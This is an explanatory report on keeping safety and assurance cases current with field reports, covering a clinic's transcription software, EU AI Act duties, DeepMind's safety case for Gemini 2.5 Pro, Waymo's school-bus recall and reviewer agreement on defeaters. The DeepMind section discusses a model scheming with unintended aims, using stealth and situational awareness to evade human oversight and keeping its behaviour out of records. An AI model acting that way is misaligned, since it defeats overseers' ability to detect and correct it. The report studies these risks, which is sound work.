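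Diemert develops this into a method for dynamic assurance cases, which take in live data while a system is in use. People express their belief in a claim in words such as "very high", and software calculates the resulting belief in the claims it supports. The belief can depend on whether a piece of evidence exists or on the current value of an indicator. Before the system goes into use, its operators set the minimum belief required to keep it running. They then monitor the belief and choose a response if it falls below that minimum. Diemert evaluated the method with several analyses and one case study. In the clinic, such software could react to a rise in quick signatures by itself, but a person would still have to enter the nurse's remark and decide how seriously to take it.

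### Indicators from a list of doubts

A list of doubts can also help people decide what to monitor. Rees, Casey and colleagues (2023), in *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation*, tried this with the assurance case for the equipment that must remove a high-energy proton beam from CERN's Large Hadron Collider before the beam damages the machine.

Members of the team that built the argument reviewed it and chose 19 performance indicators. They took most of these from important claims, doubts they had accepted and undeveloped parts of the argument. For example, the case claims that the control room will learn of any failure in the detectors that monitor the beam. The corresponding indicator is the number of critical detector failures that go unreported, which should be less than one per run.

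Seven of the indicators are leading, meaning they track harmless events that may come before a harmful one. The other 12 are lagging and track hazards, losses and breached safeguards. Rees and colleagues recommend using both kinds, because a lagging indicator changes only after something has gone wrong, and a leading one may signal trouble that never comes. In the clinic, the share of evening notes that clinicians sign within ten seconds would be a leading indicator. The number of signed notes that list a discontinued drug would be a lagging one.

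CERN's experts reviewed the indicators, found them reasonable, and said that CERN's existing system for analysing failures already covers most of these indicators. This is reassuring about the method, since it led outsiders to much the same measures that the machine's own engineers had chosen, but it also means that CERN gained few new ones. The discussions also helped identify some "potentially unrealized loss events", apparently losses that people hadn't considered. Rees and colleagues also argue that indicators keep a safety case up to date, but they support this with general reasoning and report no results from using the indicators.

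The clinic could still borrow the idea of starting with accepted doubts. When people accept a doubt, they are relying on the problem staying small, and an indicator can show if it is growing.

### Report A, from arrival to decision

The clinic can combine these methods if it agrees in advance what starts each step and how long each one may take. This example, including the deadlines below, is invented, and another clinic might reasonably choose different deadlines.

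| Trigger | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports a problem that would weaken a claim if it were real | 1 working day | Record the defeater and mark the claims it affects as unsupported |
| Nothing else in the clinic would catch the resulting errors | 2 working days | Restrict use, or record why this is unnecessary |
| The restriction starts | 4 weeks | Complete the investigation |
| The officer proposes to close or accept the doubt | 1 week | Someone who didn't write the case decides |
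| The clinic misses a deadline | Same day | Keep the restriction and tell the medical director |

The last row matters most. If a restriction simply expired after four weeks, a busy officer could end it by doing nothing.

On Monday the officer records the nurse's remark as a defeater against the inference from the simulated study to the claim that clinicians catch significant errors before signing. This suspends that claim and the overall safety claim that depends on it.

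The clinic has to decide by Wednesday whether to restrict the software. Some restriction is necessary because no one checks notes after a clinician signs them. Switching the software off in the evenings would leave tired clinicians with more typing, so the clinic instead asks them to leave evening drafts unsigned and review them the next morning.

The officer then checks this repair for side effects, as Kelly and McDermid advise, and finds that if a patient goes to hospital during the night, the doctors there won't have the evening's note. The officer adds this as a new defeater, and the clinic asks clinicians to record any change of medication by hand before they go home.

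The investigation covers the previous four weeks, when clinicians signed 160 of the 400 evening notes within ten seconds. An assessor compares these 160 signed notes and 160 daytime notes with the recordings. Significant errors remain in 12 of the evening notes (7.5%) and two of the daytime notes (1.3%). The original drafts had errors about equally often in both groups, so the difference probably arose when clinicians reviewed them, which supports the nurse's report.

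The clinic can't close or accept the doubt on this evidence. It corrects the 14 notes, tells the patients concerned and starts checking the other evening notes already on file. It limits the number of evening appointments and sets aside time at the end of each session to review drafts. Clinicians may then sign notes in the evening again, provided that for four weeks a colleague compares every evening note with its recording the next morning.

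In those four weeks, clinicians sign six of 400 evening notes within ten seconds, and the colleague finds significant errors in two. At 95% confidence, the true rate of notes with significant errors could be as high as about 1.6%, or one or two evening notes a week. The original defeater no longer describes the clinic, but the six quick signatures suggest that clinicians still sign some notes unread. The officer replaces the defeater with a narrower one, *Unless clinicians occasionally sign an evening note unread*, and proposes to accept it.

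The medical director, who had no part in writing the case, agrees to accept the doubt for six months. The officer must reopen it sooner if clinicians sign more than 5% of a week's evening notes within ten seconds, if anyone else reports unread notes, or if the supplier updates the software. The officer also adds the new limit on appointments to the case as context. If a manager later books more patients than the limit allows, that will challenge the case even if nobody complains.

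If errors had been equally rare in both groups and the clinic had shown that clinicians read their evening drafts, the officer could have eliminated the doubt and lifted the restriction. If the clinic had deleted the recordings, the officer could not have quickly checked whether the nurse was right, and the restriction would have stayed. A clinic that wants to resolve complaints therefore has to decide in advance how long to keep recordings, and weigh that against patients' privacy.

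### What the law requires

The clinic chose to follow up a nurse's remark, but the law requires some companies to collect information after they release a product. Under the EU's AI Act, the main duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems. These are systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

A European Union amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Older guidance may give earlier dates. For example, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which announced draft guidance on reporting serious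 incidents, gave August 2026 as the expected start of the reporting duty.

For routine monitoring, Article 72 of the Act requires a provider to actively collect and review data on how its system performs in real use. Agent Liability EU's compliance guide, *EU AI Act · Article 72*, explains that the provider must also use these data to manage risks. Under the amended text, the provider must base this monitoring on a plan and include the plan in the system's technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

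Article 73 covers serious incidents. The law firm Freshfields gives these deadlines, counted from when the provider learns of the incident:

| Incident | Latest time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

In each case the provider must report immediately, and the figure is only the outer limit. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. Reports normally go to national authorities. Under the amendment, they go to the EU's AI Office if the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. There are exceptions, including AI in regulated products.

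The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, however, it must tell the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Immediately installing a corrected version might destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that authorities may order measures, including product recalls, within seven days of a report.

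The Act doesn't require providers to write an assurance argument, so none of these provisions requires them to add the findings to one. A provider could report an incident on time, reassess the risk and correct the fault without asking which claim about the system had turned out to be false, and could leave any assurance case it had unchanged.

Some older British rules went further because they applied to organisations that had to have a safety case. Kelly and McDermid quote railway regulations from 1994 that required operators to revise their safety cases "whenever it is appropriate". A defence standard of the time required contractors to record, investigate and correct every incident that might affect safety, and to check changes in how a system was used against the assumptions in its safety case. But Kelly and McDermid found that such standards contained little advice on how to revise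 a case, so they devised their process.

The EU's incident rules also require action later than a good assurance process would. Report A describes a habit but no harm, so it would probably not count as a serious incident. The duty to report might begin only after a patient had been harmed by an error in an unread note, and it would fall on the software's provider, not the clinic. The monitoring plan could cover earlier warnings if the provider chose to include them. A provider with an assurance case could also list in the plan which claim each data source bears on and who must review that claim when a report contradicts it. These instructions would then be part of the technical documentation, and a regulator could check whether anyone had followed them.

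## Do safety cases for AI systems use field reports?

Published safety cases for AI rarely use field reports, and the EU's AI Act does not require developers to revise a safety argument when they learn from how people use their systems. Safety cases for the most advanced models rely mainly on tests and reasoning done before release, and the doubts they list come from analysts. Makers of driverless cars hear far more from outsiders than developers of these models do. But one well-documented series of incidents, in which cars passed stopped school buses, led to a federal inquiry and a recall with no public sign that a safety case had changed.

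### Google DeepMind's case

To argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even with aims its developer did not intend, Google DeepMind combines two claims, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* explains:

- To cause severe harm, such a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which roughly means understanding what it is and what circumstances it is in.
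- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind argues that a model would need certain abilities to cause severe harm, and that its model lacks them. If both claims are true, the model cannot cause that harm. DeepMind supports the first claim with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests whose tasks stand in for the real abilities. None of this evidence is a report from someone who had worked with the model.

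DeepMind also listed some possible defeaters, and the reviewers found its argument more explicit than what most developers publish. DeepMind called these doubts important but expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, the doubts stay open because nobody has justified accepting them.

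The six reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their concerns. They then checked its scope and logic, modelled the system, and independently worked out how it might cause harm. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and criticised each other's findings. They added the results to DeepMind's diagram. The team also wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the safety case is not good enough. These concern the limits of the tests, the reliance on human oversight, and the lack of evidence about how the organisation works.

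The review included field incidents, but only from other companies. DeepMind reasons that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers found no worked examples supporting this, only a short passage asserting that oversight had been enough in the past to stop all but the most skilled saboteurs, which is close to arguing from an absence of complaints.

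The reviewers answered with two counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single harmful change got through without any stealth because ordinary controls failed.

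The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one because Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' threshold for "severe harm". DeepMind had not defined the term in its case, so the reviewers set the threshold themselves at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Both events were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that overseers who miss an honest mistake might still notice deliberate sabotage, but it would need evidence for that too.

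The reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model performs poorly on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak evidence that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use. They gave no numerical likelihoods because the figures would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Records of how the model behaves with DeepMind's own staff would be directly relevant to whether it has these abilities in real use. The records could not settle whether it lacks them, however, because a model that was good at stealth would also be good at keeping its behaviour out of the records.

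The review shows that outsiders can find substantial problems in about four person-months. It is weaker evidence that Assurance 2.0 is the way to find them, because Robin Bloomfield, who co-developed the method, helped to design and write the review, and no second team used another method. Many of the concerns the reviewers later raised were already in their pooled notes from the first, unstructured reading. They had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, which may have helped, but the members with more experience of AI and safety work also spotted more. The reviewers never fully analysed a few of the early concerns, including that the case is about whether the model *can* scheme and not whether it tends to.

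### A case that expires

DeepMind's case applies to the model's "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers find this limit too informal, because it isn't tied to anything measurable and the developer will be improving the model in the meantime. Situational awareness and the planning and creativity that stealth depends on all make an AI agent more useful, so DeepMind is trying to build some of the abilities that its argument relies on the model lacking.

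The reviewers recommend adding an argument about what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. They also want a list of events that trigger a reassessment, such as a model update or a wider deployment, and a process for collecting near misses and odd behaviour and using them to update the hazard log and the estimate of remaining risk. DeepMind's paper defines no such process. The published case does not indicate which claim an employee's report of strange model behaviour would affect or who would check.

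In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a similar criticism of safety cases for advanced AI in general. In older safety-critical industries, engineers start a case during development and maintain it until they retire the system. Most of the AI work they examine concentrates on the decision to deploy, and the argument is that a model is safe to release because its developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Aircraft engineers also test for failure, but their case depends just as much on the design decisions they made during development to reduce the chance of harm.

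Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision people have already made. They acknowledge that several of the works they criticise mention monitoring after release, so their complaint is that the subject gets too little attention. Many of those works are also theoretical sketches of what a case might look like, with no users whose reports they could include. We can therefore infer little from the lack of reports about what a developer would do with a real case. DeepMind's case is better evidence for the criticism because it concerns a model that people were using.

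### Where field evidence would fit

A developer could include field reports without needing a new kind of safety case. Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational or field data, and model-based. The families are meant to overlap, so one item can belong to several. An unprompted complaint would most naturally count as field data. Judging by the families' names, a planned laboratory study of users would most naturally count as empirical evidence, and a study of people using the live product could count as both empirical evidence and field data.

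User studies differ from complaints because researchers decide beforehand what to ask and whom to include, so they can calculate a rate. A developer that files both under "user feedback" could easily mistake an absence of complaints for a study result.

Lee and colleagues also describe software that would keep a safety case up to date with results from tests and operational monitoring, and a registry that would keep each approved version so that auditors could trace changes. They note that discussions of AI safety mostly take place before any harm, when people have to infer how severe it would be. Field reports are one of the few ways to replace such inferences with observations.

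One of their reasons for updating a case is that the supplier of an AI model may change it without notice. This applies directly to organisations like the clinic in the earlier examples, even if they have changed nothing themselves. A sudden run of complaints may then be the first sign that the evidence in the safety case describes an older model.

### Defeaters without users

Some recent safety cases for AI systems record defeaters systematically. In *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry*, Casey, Naik and colleagues (2025) apply eliminative argumentation to an AI system that monitors data sent to the ground by a robotic arm used in human spaceflight. Besides the rate of false alarms, they consider how these affect operators. One defeater is that operators may stop taking the system's warnings seriously after too many false ones.

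An operator could have raised that doubt after a month of night shifts, but the analysts recorded it during development and use the argument to decide what to evaluate next. This is a good use of defeaters, because the designers can still reduce the number of false alarms. Analysts can also attach later field reports to the defeater, such as an operator's remark after launch that "everyone ignores it now".

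An organisation can also inherit doubts from its supplier's case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine RobotCorp, a company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write code for its products. RobotCorp starts from DeepMind's published case. Barrett and colleagues withdraw the reason that case gave for trusting human oversight and document how this changes the defeaters about oversight. They also record challenges about timing, including that the model may become more capable while the claim is still in force and that code it has written may already be in robots that customers have bought.

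Documenting the changes lets a reader see which doubts came with the supplier's case and which arose from the new use. A clinic could do the same with its software supplier's safety case, marking each doubt as inherited, changed or new. RobotCorp is fictional, so its list shows how to keep such a record but not what users of a real coding agent would add.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest that decision-makers who feel uneasy about a case should look for defeaters. OpenAI's testers felt this kind of unease about the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

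### How Waymo hears about problems

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has publicly described how it argues for safety and how it collects concerns. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out the company's approach to showing an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo's *safe to deploy* (2025) lists twelve criteria for judging whether the remaining risk is low enough.

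*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises Waymo's "Case Credibility Assessment", in which the company keeps monitoring its cars, looks for gaps and challenges, and updates its arguments and evidence. A separate Field Safety Program gathers concerns about software already on the road. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), these concerns come from employees, riders, suppliers and the public.

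In principle, a passer-by's report can reach a team responsible for resolving it, and the safety case is supposed to change when monitoring reveals a gap. The school bus incidents show what happened in practice, as far as the public record goes.

### From a news report to a recall

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety, opened an inquiry on 17 October based on a single media report of the incident, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

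A single report couldn't show how often this happened, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA concluded that other incidents were likely and set out to find them.

The most persistent reports came from Austin, Texas, where the school district had been counting violations since the start of the school year. Buses there carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm, so the district had video as well as drivers' accounts. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 violations, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to assure the district that it had updated the software. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and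 from school.

Four days later Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited the letter in an email to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). She asked whether the company would pause as requested, had a fix, and planned to file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall on 2 December. A district spokesperson told CBS News that the company had refused to pause.

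The district's reports did not start the federal inquiry, and Waymo doesn't credit them with revealing the fault. Waymo says in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its own monitoring picked up the first known incident, also on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and all the affected cars had it by 17 November.

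The fault came from two features that were reasonable separately. The software was designed not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. An update released widely in mid-September changed how it predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes misclassified a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions from this behaviour.

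Waymo had finished installing the update three days before the letter, which suggests that the district influenced the decision to file a recall more than it influenced the repair. But Waymo had reassured the district on 5 November, so the two were already in contact, and the citations may have contributed to the rise that engineers were studying. We can't tell from the public documents how much the complaints mattered.

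### After the repair

Some of the five violations that alarmed the district may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, because Waymo installed it gradually between 5 and 17 November. The gradual installation is harder to use as an explanation for later violations. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, which is five more in eight weeks, or about 0.6 a week. The rate had fallen, though schools were closed for part of that time.

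An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a bus in Austin. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A software update that made cars wait for school buses would not have prevented this if a remote assistant could still wrongly tell the car that the bus was not one it had to wait for.

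In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the repair. The problem therefore outlasted the repair, but this doesn't show that the repair failed to help or made things worse, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months and the period since then is much longer. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

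### The same events as defeaters

The recall report explains the fault and the repair but doesn't mention a claim in any safety case. The table below illustrates how a safety officer could have recorded the events, and is not Waymo's or NHTSA's own analysis. The claim in the table is that *Waymo's cars stay stopped for a school bus until it has turned off its red lights and pulled in its stop arm*.

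| Date | Event | Possible entry in the case |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car in Atlanta drives around a stopped bus | D1, against the claim: *Unless cars drive on too early.* Open. |
| October | Engineers find a cause in the software | D1 is true. |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates every affected car | The update is offered as an answer to D1. D2, against that answer: *Unless cars also drive on for other reasons.* Open. |
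| 20 November | The district counts five violations since Waymo's reassurance | Possible support for D2. Check which cars had the update. |
| 12 January 2026 | A remote assistant gives the wrong answer | D2 is true. D3, against the claim: *Unless remote assistants misjudge a bus's signals.* Open. |
| November 2026 | NHTSA finds that most incidents came after the update | D1 stays open until someone has explained these incidents. |

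The entry for the update matters most. Waymo found and fixed a real cause, but the district had complained that cars were passing buses, whatever the reason. An officer who closed D1 when the update was complete would have addressed only that cause, not the full complaint. With D2 on record, the next violation would have immediately counted as evidence against the repair.

As in the clinic's case, the wording of the claim affects how much the reports matter. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Such comparisons matter if Waymo claims only that its cars are no more dangerous than human drivers, but one confirmed video of a violation refutes a claim that its cars always obey the law around school buses.

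### What outsiders can see

These reports were unusually easy to act on because the law defines a violation, the buses have cameras, and anyone can recognise a Waymo car. The district was also independent of the company and responsible for the children. No comparable outsider observes a model that DeepMind uses internally. Employees are the most likely to notice odd behaviour, and outsiders learn of it only if the company chooses to tell them.

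NHTSA can also demand information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, asks for separate counts of complaints, field reports, lawsuits and letters from school districts over the previous three years. For each incident, it asks how Waymo first heard of it, what caused it, and whether the company took any cars off the road. It also requests video starting at least 30 seconds before each violation. Failing to answer can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day. None of the 12 requests mentions a safety case, so Waymo could answer them all without identifying a claim that the incidents put in doubt.

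The reviewers of DeepMind's case had a published argument to examine but none of these powers. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers worked mostly from public documents, so they couldn't tell which teams used the model or how anyone supervised it. The closest comparison they know of is the work of METR, which tests AI models and has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

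*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers publish as much as they can. If they withhold evidence, they should say that it exists, explain what it contributes to the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions. The paper also recommends that reviewers go through the entire argument and list its defeaters. These proposals are not binding. A reviewer with such access could follow the example of NHTSA's letter and ask for every complaint and staff report about the model, with the date and how the company learned of it, then check whether each one matches a defeater in the case.

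## Do reviewers agree when they judge defeaters?

Two people reviewing the same safety case and the same complaints may disagree about which doubts matter. The little evidence on how often this happens mostly suggests that it is common. In the most direct data, two safety experts rated the same doubts, which a language model had written, and agreed moderately at best. On one question they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers agree about defeaters that come from field reports.

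### Four things to agree about

Suppose the clinic's safety officer has turned the nurse's remark in Report A into a defeater, *Unless clinicians sign notes unread on busy evenings*. A reviewer then has four questions to answer:

| Question | What the reviewer has to decide about Report A |
|---|---|
| Is the doubt well stated? | Does the entry make clear what may be wrong, which step of the argument it affects, and why? |
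| Does it apply? | Would unread notes really weaken the inference from the simulated study to ordinary work? |
| How serious is it? | How often might it happen, and how badly could it harm a patient? |
| Is the case still acceptable? | Should the clinic keep using the software while the doubt is open? |

Two reviewers can agree on some of these questions and disagree on others. Both might find the sentence clear, but one thinks the safety claim depends on the simulated study and the other thinks the accuracy test is enough. Or both might call the doubt serious, but only one trusts the clinic's plan to check evening notes the next morning. A single agreement figure would not show these differences, so it matters which question the reviewers in a study answered.

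### Rating what, where and why

Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, had a language model write 171 defeaters for two industrial assurance cases. One covers adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and the other covers the equipment that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Each defeater stated what the flaw is, where in the argument it belongs, and why it is a problem.

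Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed the reviewers' ratings, which they also used to train an automatic classifier. The reviewers had worked independently, with help from experts on the two systems. They gave each part a mark:

- 0 if it was absent or didn't meet the requirements,
- 1 if it was present but generic, and
- 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

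One cruise control defeater was that the effectiveness of the car's "black box" radar and machine learning system is uncertain. It scored 1 for "what" because the uncertainty was vague, and 0 for "where" because it didn't refer to a particular claim. Its reason, that nobody can predict or prevent a system's failures without understanding how it works inside, scored 2 for "why". One CERN defeater was that the machine relies entirely on one system to detect dangerous loss of the beam. It scored 2 for both "what" and "where" because it specified that system and the claim affected, but only 1 for "why" because the reason was a broad assumption that the system might fail.

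The first reason doesn't obviously deserve a higher mark than the second. Both amount to the claim that a component might fail in a way the argument doesn't cover. A reviewer who knows the collider well might find the CERN reason specific enough.

Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two reviewers would reach by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance. (It is named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, not the philosopher whose ideas lie behind the counts of eliminated doubts.) The results were:

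| Part of the defeater | Cruise control, 75 defeaters | CERN, 97 defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why | −0.024 | 0.147 |

In both cases the reviewers agreed most about "where", probably because it is easier to check whether a defeater identifies a claim. They agreed least about "why", which depends most on what each reviewer finds convincing.

The sources give different numbers of defeaters and reviewers. Viger and colleagues report 171 defeaters. Rohlinger and colleagues mention both 171 and 172, and their figures of 75 and 97 add up to 172. They analyse ratings from two reviewers, but Viger (2025) mentions three in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk with the same title as the 2024 paper. One extra defeater would hardly change the results. A third reviewer matters more, because the kappas describe only one pair, and another pair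 might have produced different kappas.

### How to read a kappa near zero

For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, the two reviewers gave these marks:

| Mark | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 |

The two reviewers gave the same mark to 42 of the 75 defeaters, or 56%. If each reviewer had given as many 0s, 1s and 2s as they actually did, but at random, both would on average have given a 2 to 55 × 50 / 75 = 36.67 defeaters, a 1 to 19 × 24 / 75 = 6.08, and a 0 to 0.01. They would therefore have agreed on 42.76 defeaters by chance, or 57%.

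Kappa is the number of agreements beyond chance, divided by the largest number beyond chance that was possible:

κ = (42 − 42.76) / (75 − 42.76) = −0.024

Chance agreement is high because both reviewers gave most defeaters a 2. If they had spread their marks evenly, chance would have produced only 25 agreements, and the same 42 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.34.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose two reviewers sort 100 doubts into "good" and "weak" and agree on 84 of them. If each calls half the doubts good, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is 0.68. If each calls 90 of them good, they would agree on 82 by chance, and kappa is only 0.11. The reviewers agree equally often in both cases, so a low kappa doesn't mean that they judged carelessly or at random. They may both have recognised that most of the doubts were good.

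But lopsided marks don't fully explain the cruise control result. Reviewer 1 gave less than full marks to 20 of the reasons, and reviewer 2 to 25. The totals above imply that both reviewers marked down only six or seven of the same reasons. If they had picked their 20 and 25 reasons at random, the expected overlap would have been 6.7. The reviewers agreed that most of the reasons were good, but they showed no sign of agreeing on which ones were weak.

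This matters if someone uses the ratings to screen doubts. Suppose a safety officer sends back every defeater whose reason is rated below 2. Using reviewer 1's ratings, the officer would send back 20 defeaters, but 13 or 14 of those would pass under reviewer 2's ratings.

The overlap was slightly better for CERN. One reviewer marked down 32 reasons and the other 28. They had 12 or 13 in common, compared with about nine expected by chance.

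The reviewers gave different marks for "why" to 69 defeaters across the two cases. Nearly all of these disagreements were about whether the reason for a doubt was specific enough, rather than whether it had a reason at all. Because the reviewers hardly ever gave a 0, at least 65 of the 69 disagreements were between "generic" and "specific and reasonable".

The samples are also small. The rough 95% range for kappa is −0.28 to 0.24 for cruise control and −0.07 to 0.37 for CERN. These results can't rule out slight or even fair agreement about "why", but they make strong agreement very unlikely for this pair of reviewers and this scale. They also don't show that the reviewers were more consistent in one case than the other.

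The reviewers agreed on both the "what" and "why" marks for 31 of the 75 cruise control defeaters and 40 of the 97 CERN ones, which is 41% in each case.

Rohlinger and colleagues also report kappas as low as −0.50, which they describe as worse-than-chance agreement between the human raters. Those figures cover only a subset, mostly defeaters on which the reviewers had disagreed about "what" or "why". Selecting disagreements lowers the measured agreement, so the figures for all 172 defeaters are the ones to use.

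### Well stated, but does it apply?

A clear doubt can still be wrong or irrelevant. Viger and colleagues report that about 52% of the machine-written defeaters gave concrete information in all three parts, and only about 5% contained irreparable errors, such as complete irrelevance. But the developers of the two assurance cases in the study confirmed only 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or real errors in the argument. Even if all the confirmed defeaters were among the 52% that were concrete, the developers did not confirm about half of that group.

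Scoring how well people write their doubts therefore doesn't measure whether those doubts should change the case. This also applies to field reports. An articulate patient's complaint may get full marks for "what", "where" and "why" but turn out to be about an old printout, while a receptionist's mumbled remark may be true even if it gets a 0 for "where".

The 25% was confirmed by the people who built each case, and a second group might have confirmed a different 25%, so the figure doesn't show how consistently people decide whether a doubt applies. Developers know their system best, but they also have a reason to think they have already dealt with an objection. Viger also describes a study in which eight practitioners used the method on their own assurance cases and added about 32% of the suggested defeaters. That is similar to the developers' figure, but the practitioners were deciding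 what would be useful in a case, which is a slightly different question, and similar percentages don't show that two groups would choose the same defeaters.

### Do two doubts say the same thing?

Reviewers can agree closely when the question is narrower. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to find defeaters for two cases whose defeaters people had already listed. The CERN case had 103, and part of a case about a drone's battery had 20. Two of the researchers independently compared the model's answers with the lists and labelled each one a complete match, a partial match or no match. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.81.

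This result can't be compared directly with those for "what", "where" and "why", although it looks far better. The researchers apparently calculated kappa after they had discussed and finalised their labels, and discussion removes disagreements. They also discarded one answer because one of them saw a match and the other didn't. And deciding whether two sentences express the same doubt is easier than deciding whether the doubt is any good. A reviewer can see that "The sensors may not be properly calibrated" resembles "unless there are incorrect readings" without judging whether either is a good objection.

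The result is still useful for the clinic, because the officer must decide whether a new complaint matches a defeater already in the case. People can probably make that decision fairly consistently, at least after discussing it. Real complaints may be harder to match than the model's answers, which were tidy statements about a single claim.

### Reviewers who notice different faults

In all of these studies, the reviewers judged doubts they were given. A reviewer of a real case also has to notice what is wrong with it. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues provide some evidence on this in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two of them separately read three published safety cases and marked every piece of reasoning that seemed faulty. They used two readers to find more faults rather than to test consistency.

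| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different faults in total | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically in Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Managing Europe's whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Storing radioactive waste in clay in Switzerland | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

(The two reviewers later agreed that one of the three faults A had found in the waste case was sound reasoning.)

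The first case often used evidence that didn't support the claim next to it, which is called an undercutting doubt in the terms used for defeaters. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that flight crew training was well designed. The case offered four statements in support, but three of them showed only that somebody had specified parts of the training.

Part of the low overlap in that case comes from how the reviewers counted. The argument used one faulty inference repeatedly. Reviewer B marked it every time, while reviewer A marked the first few and then stopped. Counting that inference only once leaves 15 different faults, of which both reviewers found only one or two. Each reviewer also found two examples of ambiguous language, with none in common.

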